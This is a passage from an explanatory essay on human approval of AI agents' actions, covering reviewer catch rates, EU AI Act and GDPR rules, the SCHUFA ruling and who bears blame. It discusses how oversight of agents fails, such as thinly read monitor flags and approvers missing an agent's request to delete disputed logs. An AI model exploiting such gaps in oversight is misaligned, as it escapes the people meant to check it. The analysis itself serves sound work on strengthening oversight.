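The estimate assumes that the two approvers miss different things. If both rely on the same summary and neither knows about the dispute, they will miss the same requests, and the true catch rate will be lower than 60%. In earlier experiments, Epping and colleagues found an extreme version of this problem: when only 10% of cells were cancerous, individuals missed about half of them, and a majority vote of several people missed even more.

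A second review can be a better safeguard than a majority vote if either reviewer can block the request. Two reviewers who each independently catch 70% of bad requests would together catch 91%, but if each wrongly refuses 3% of sound requests, together they would refuse nearly 6%. Evidence from visual search is mixed on whether a second searcher reduces the prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve detection over a second reader. A company that can use only one of these methods might reasonably choose a second reviewer for its most dangerous requests, ideally from another department.

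### What the law requires

European law has two main tests for human involvement. One is Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which applies to high-risk systems, such as those used for hiring or credit scoring. Providers must design each system so that its overseers can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it and remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For some uses of remote biometric identification, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

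These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

Article 14 mostly concerns what a person is able to do, not what they do in practice. Bodkin and colleagues note that it doesn't specify how much the overseer must understand. Displaying a warning about automation bias on the approval screen might help a provider comply, but research on that bias gives little reason to expect the warning alone to change people's decisions.

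The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, comes closer to a test of whether an approval was real. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, such as explicit consent, but even then the person can usually demand human intervention and contest the decision.

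Under guidance that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, a company can't avoid the rule by having someone click "Approve" on every decision. The human involvement must be more than a "token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. An employee who can refuse but sees only the agent's summary would have trouble meeting the last condition.

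In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied a score for her. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It reasoned that there would otherwise be a gap in legal protection, because the lender usually can't explain the score and the agency would have no duty to.

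The judgment suggests that having a person at the end of the process doesn't make the decision a human one if the machine's output largely determines the result. It doesn't specify how strong that influence must be. A bank could use planted cases or blind reviews to show that its staff really decide.

Most approvals of agents' work fall outside both rules. Deleting old logs isn't normally a high-risk use of AI or a decision about a particular person, so whether anyone reads the request is largely up to the company.

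### Who answers for a formal approval

Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies and argued that they can do harm. People often can't provide the oversight the policies call for. The policies also make it easier for governments to adopt faulty systems, because having a human in the process reassures the public and lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the system. Green proposed that agencies first justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works, and that the public then have a say.

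For the storage agent, the company would reverse the usual order by testing approvers with planted bad requests before relying on the approval step. If they caught too few, the company would have to restrict the agent instead of reminding people to be careful. Demanding this evidence could delay useful systems, and imperfect oversight may still be better than none. An approver who catches 14% of bad requests can still add some protection, as long as nobody relies on that approver to catch the other 86%.

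After an accident, the approver can become what Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the nearest human absorbs the blame and so protects the technology's reputation. One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected and the pilots lost control. Public accounts focused on the pilots' errors, although years of automation had given them little practice at flying by hand in such conditions.

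An employee who approves 200 requests a day is in a similar position. If one of the approved actions destroys evidence in a lawsuit, the log will show the employee's name, but not those of the manager who set the workload or the developer who designed the summary. The problem grows as agents do more work. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that automated monitors at Anthropic flag roughly 100,000 records of agents' activity a week, and that people read about 50 of them. It would make no sense to hold those readers responsible for the records they didn't read.

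There is still a good case for naming someone. Bodkin and colleagues cite experiments by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. Naming someone also gives the customer with the disputed invoice a person to ask.

People should answer for the things they control. The employee can fairly answer for approving the deletion of disputed logs if the request clearly showed that it would delete them and that they were disputed, and if the employee had time to read it. Whoever assigned one person 200 requests a day should answer for the ones nobody could have read, and whoever designed the screen should answer for a dispute it left out. The company can record who is responsible for what before the agent starts work, when nobody yet has a reason to blame the person who clicked.
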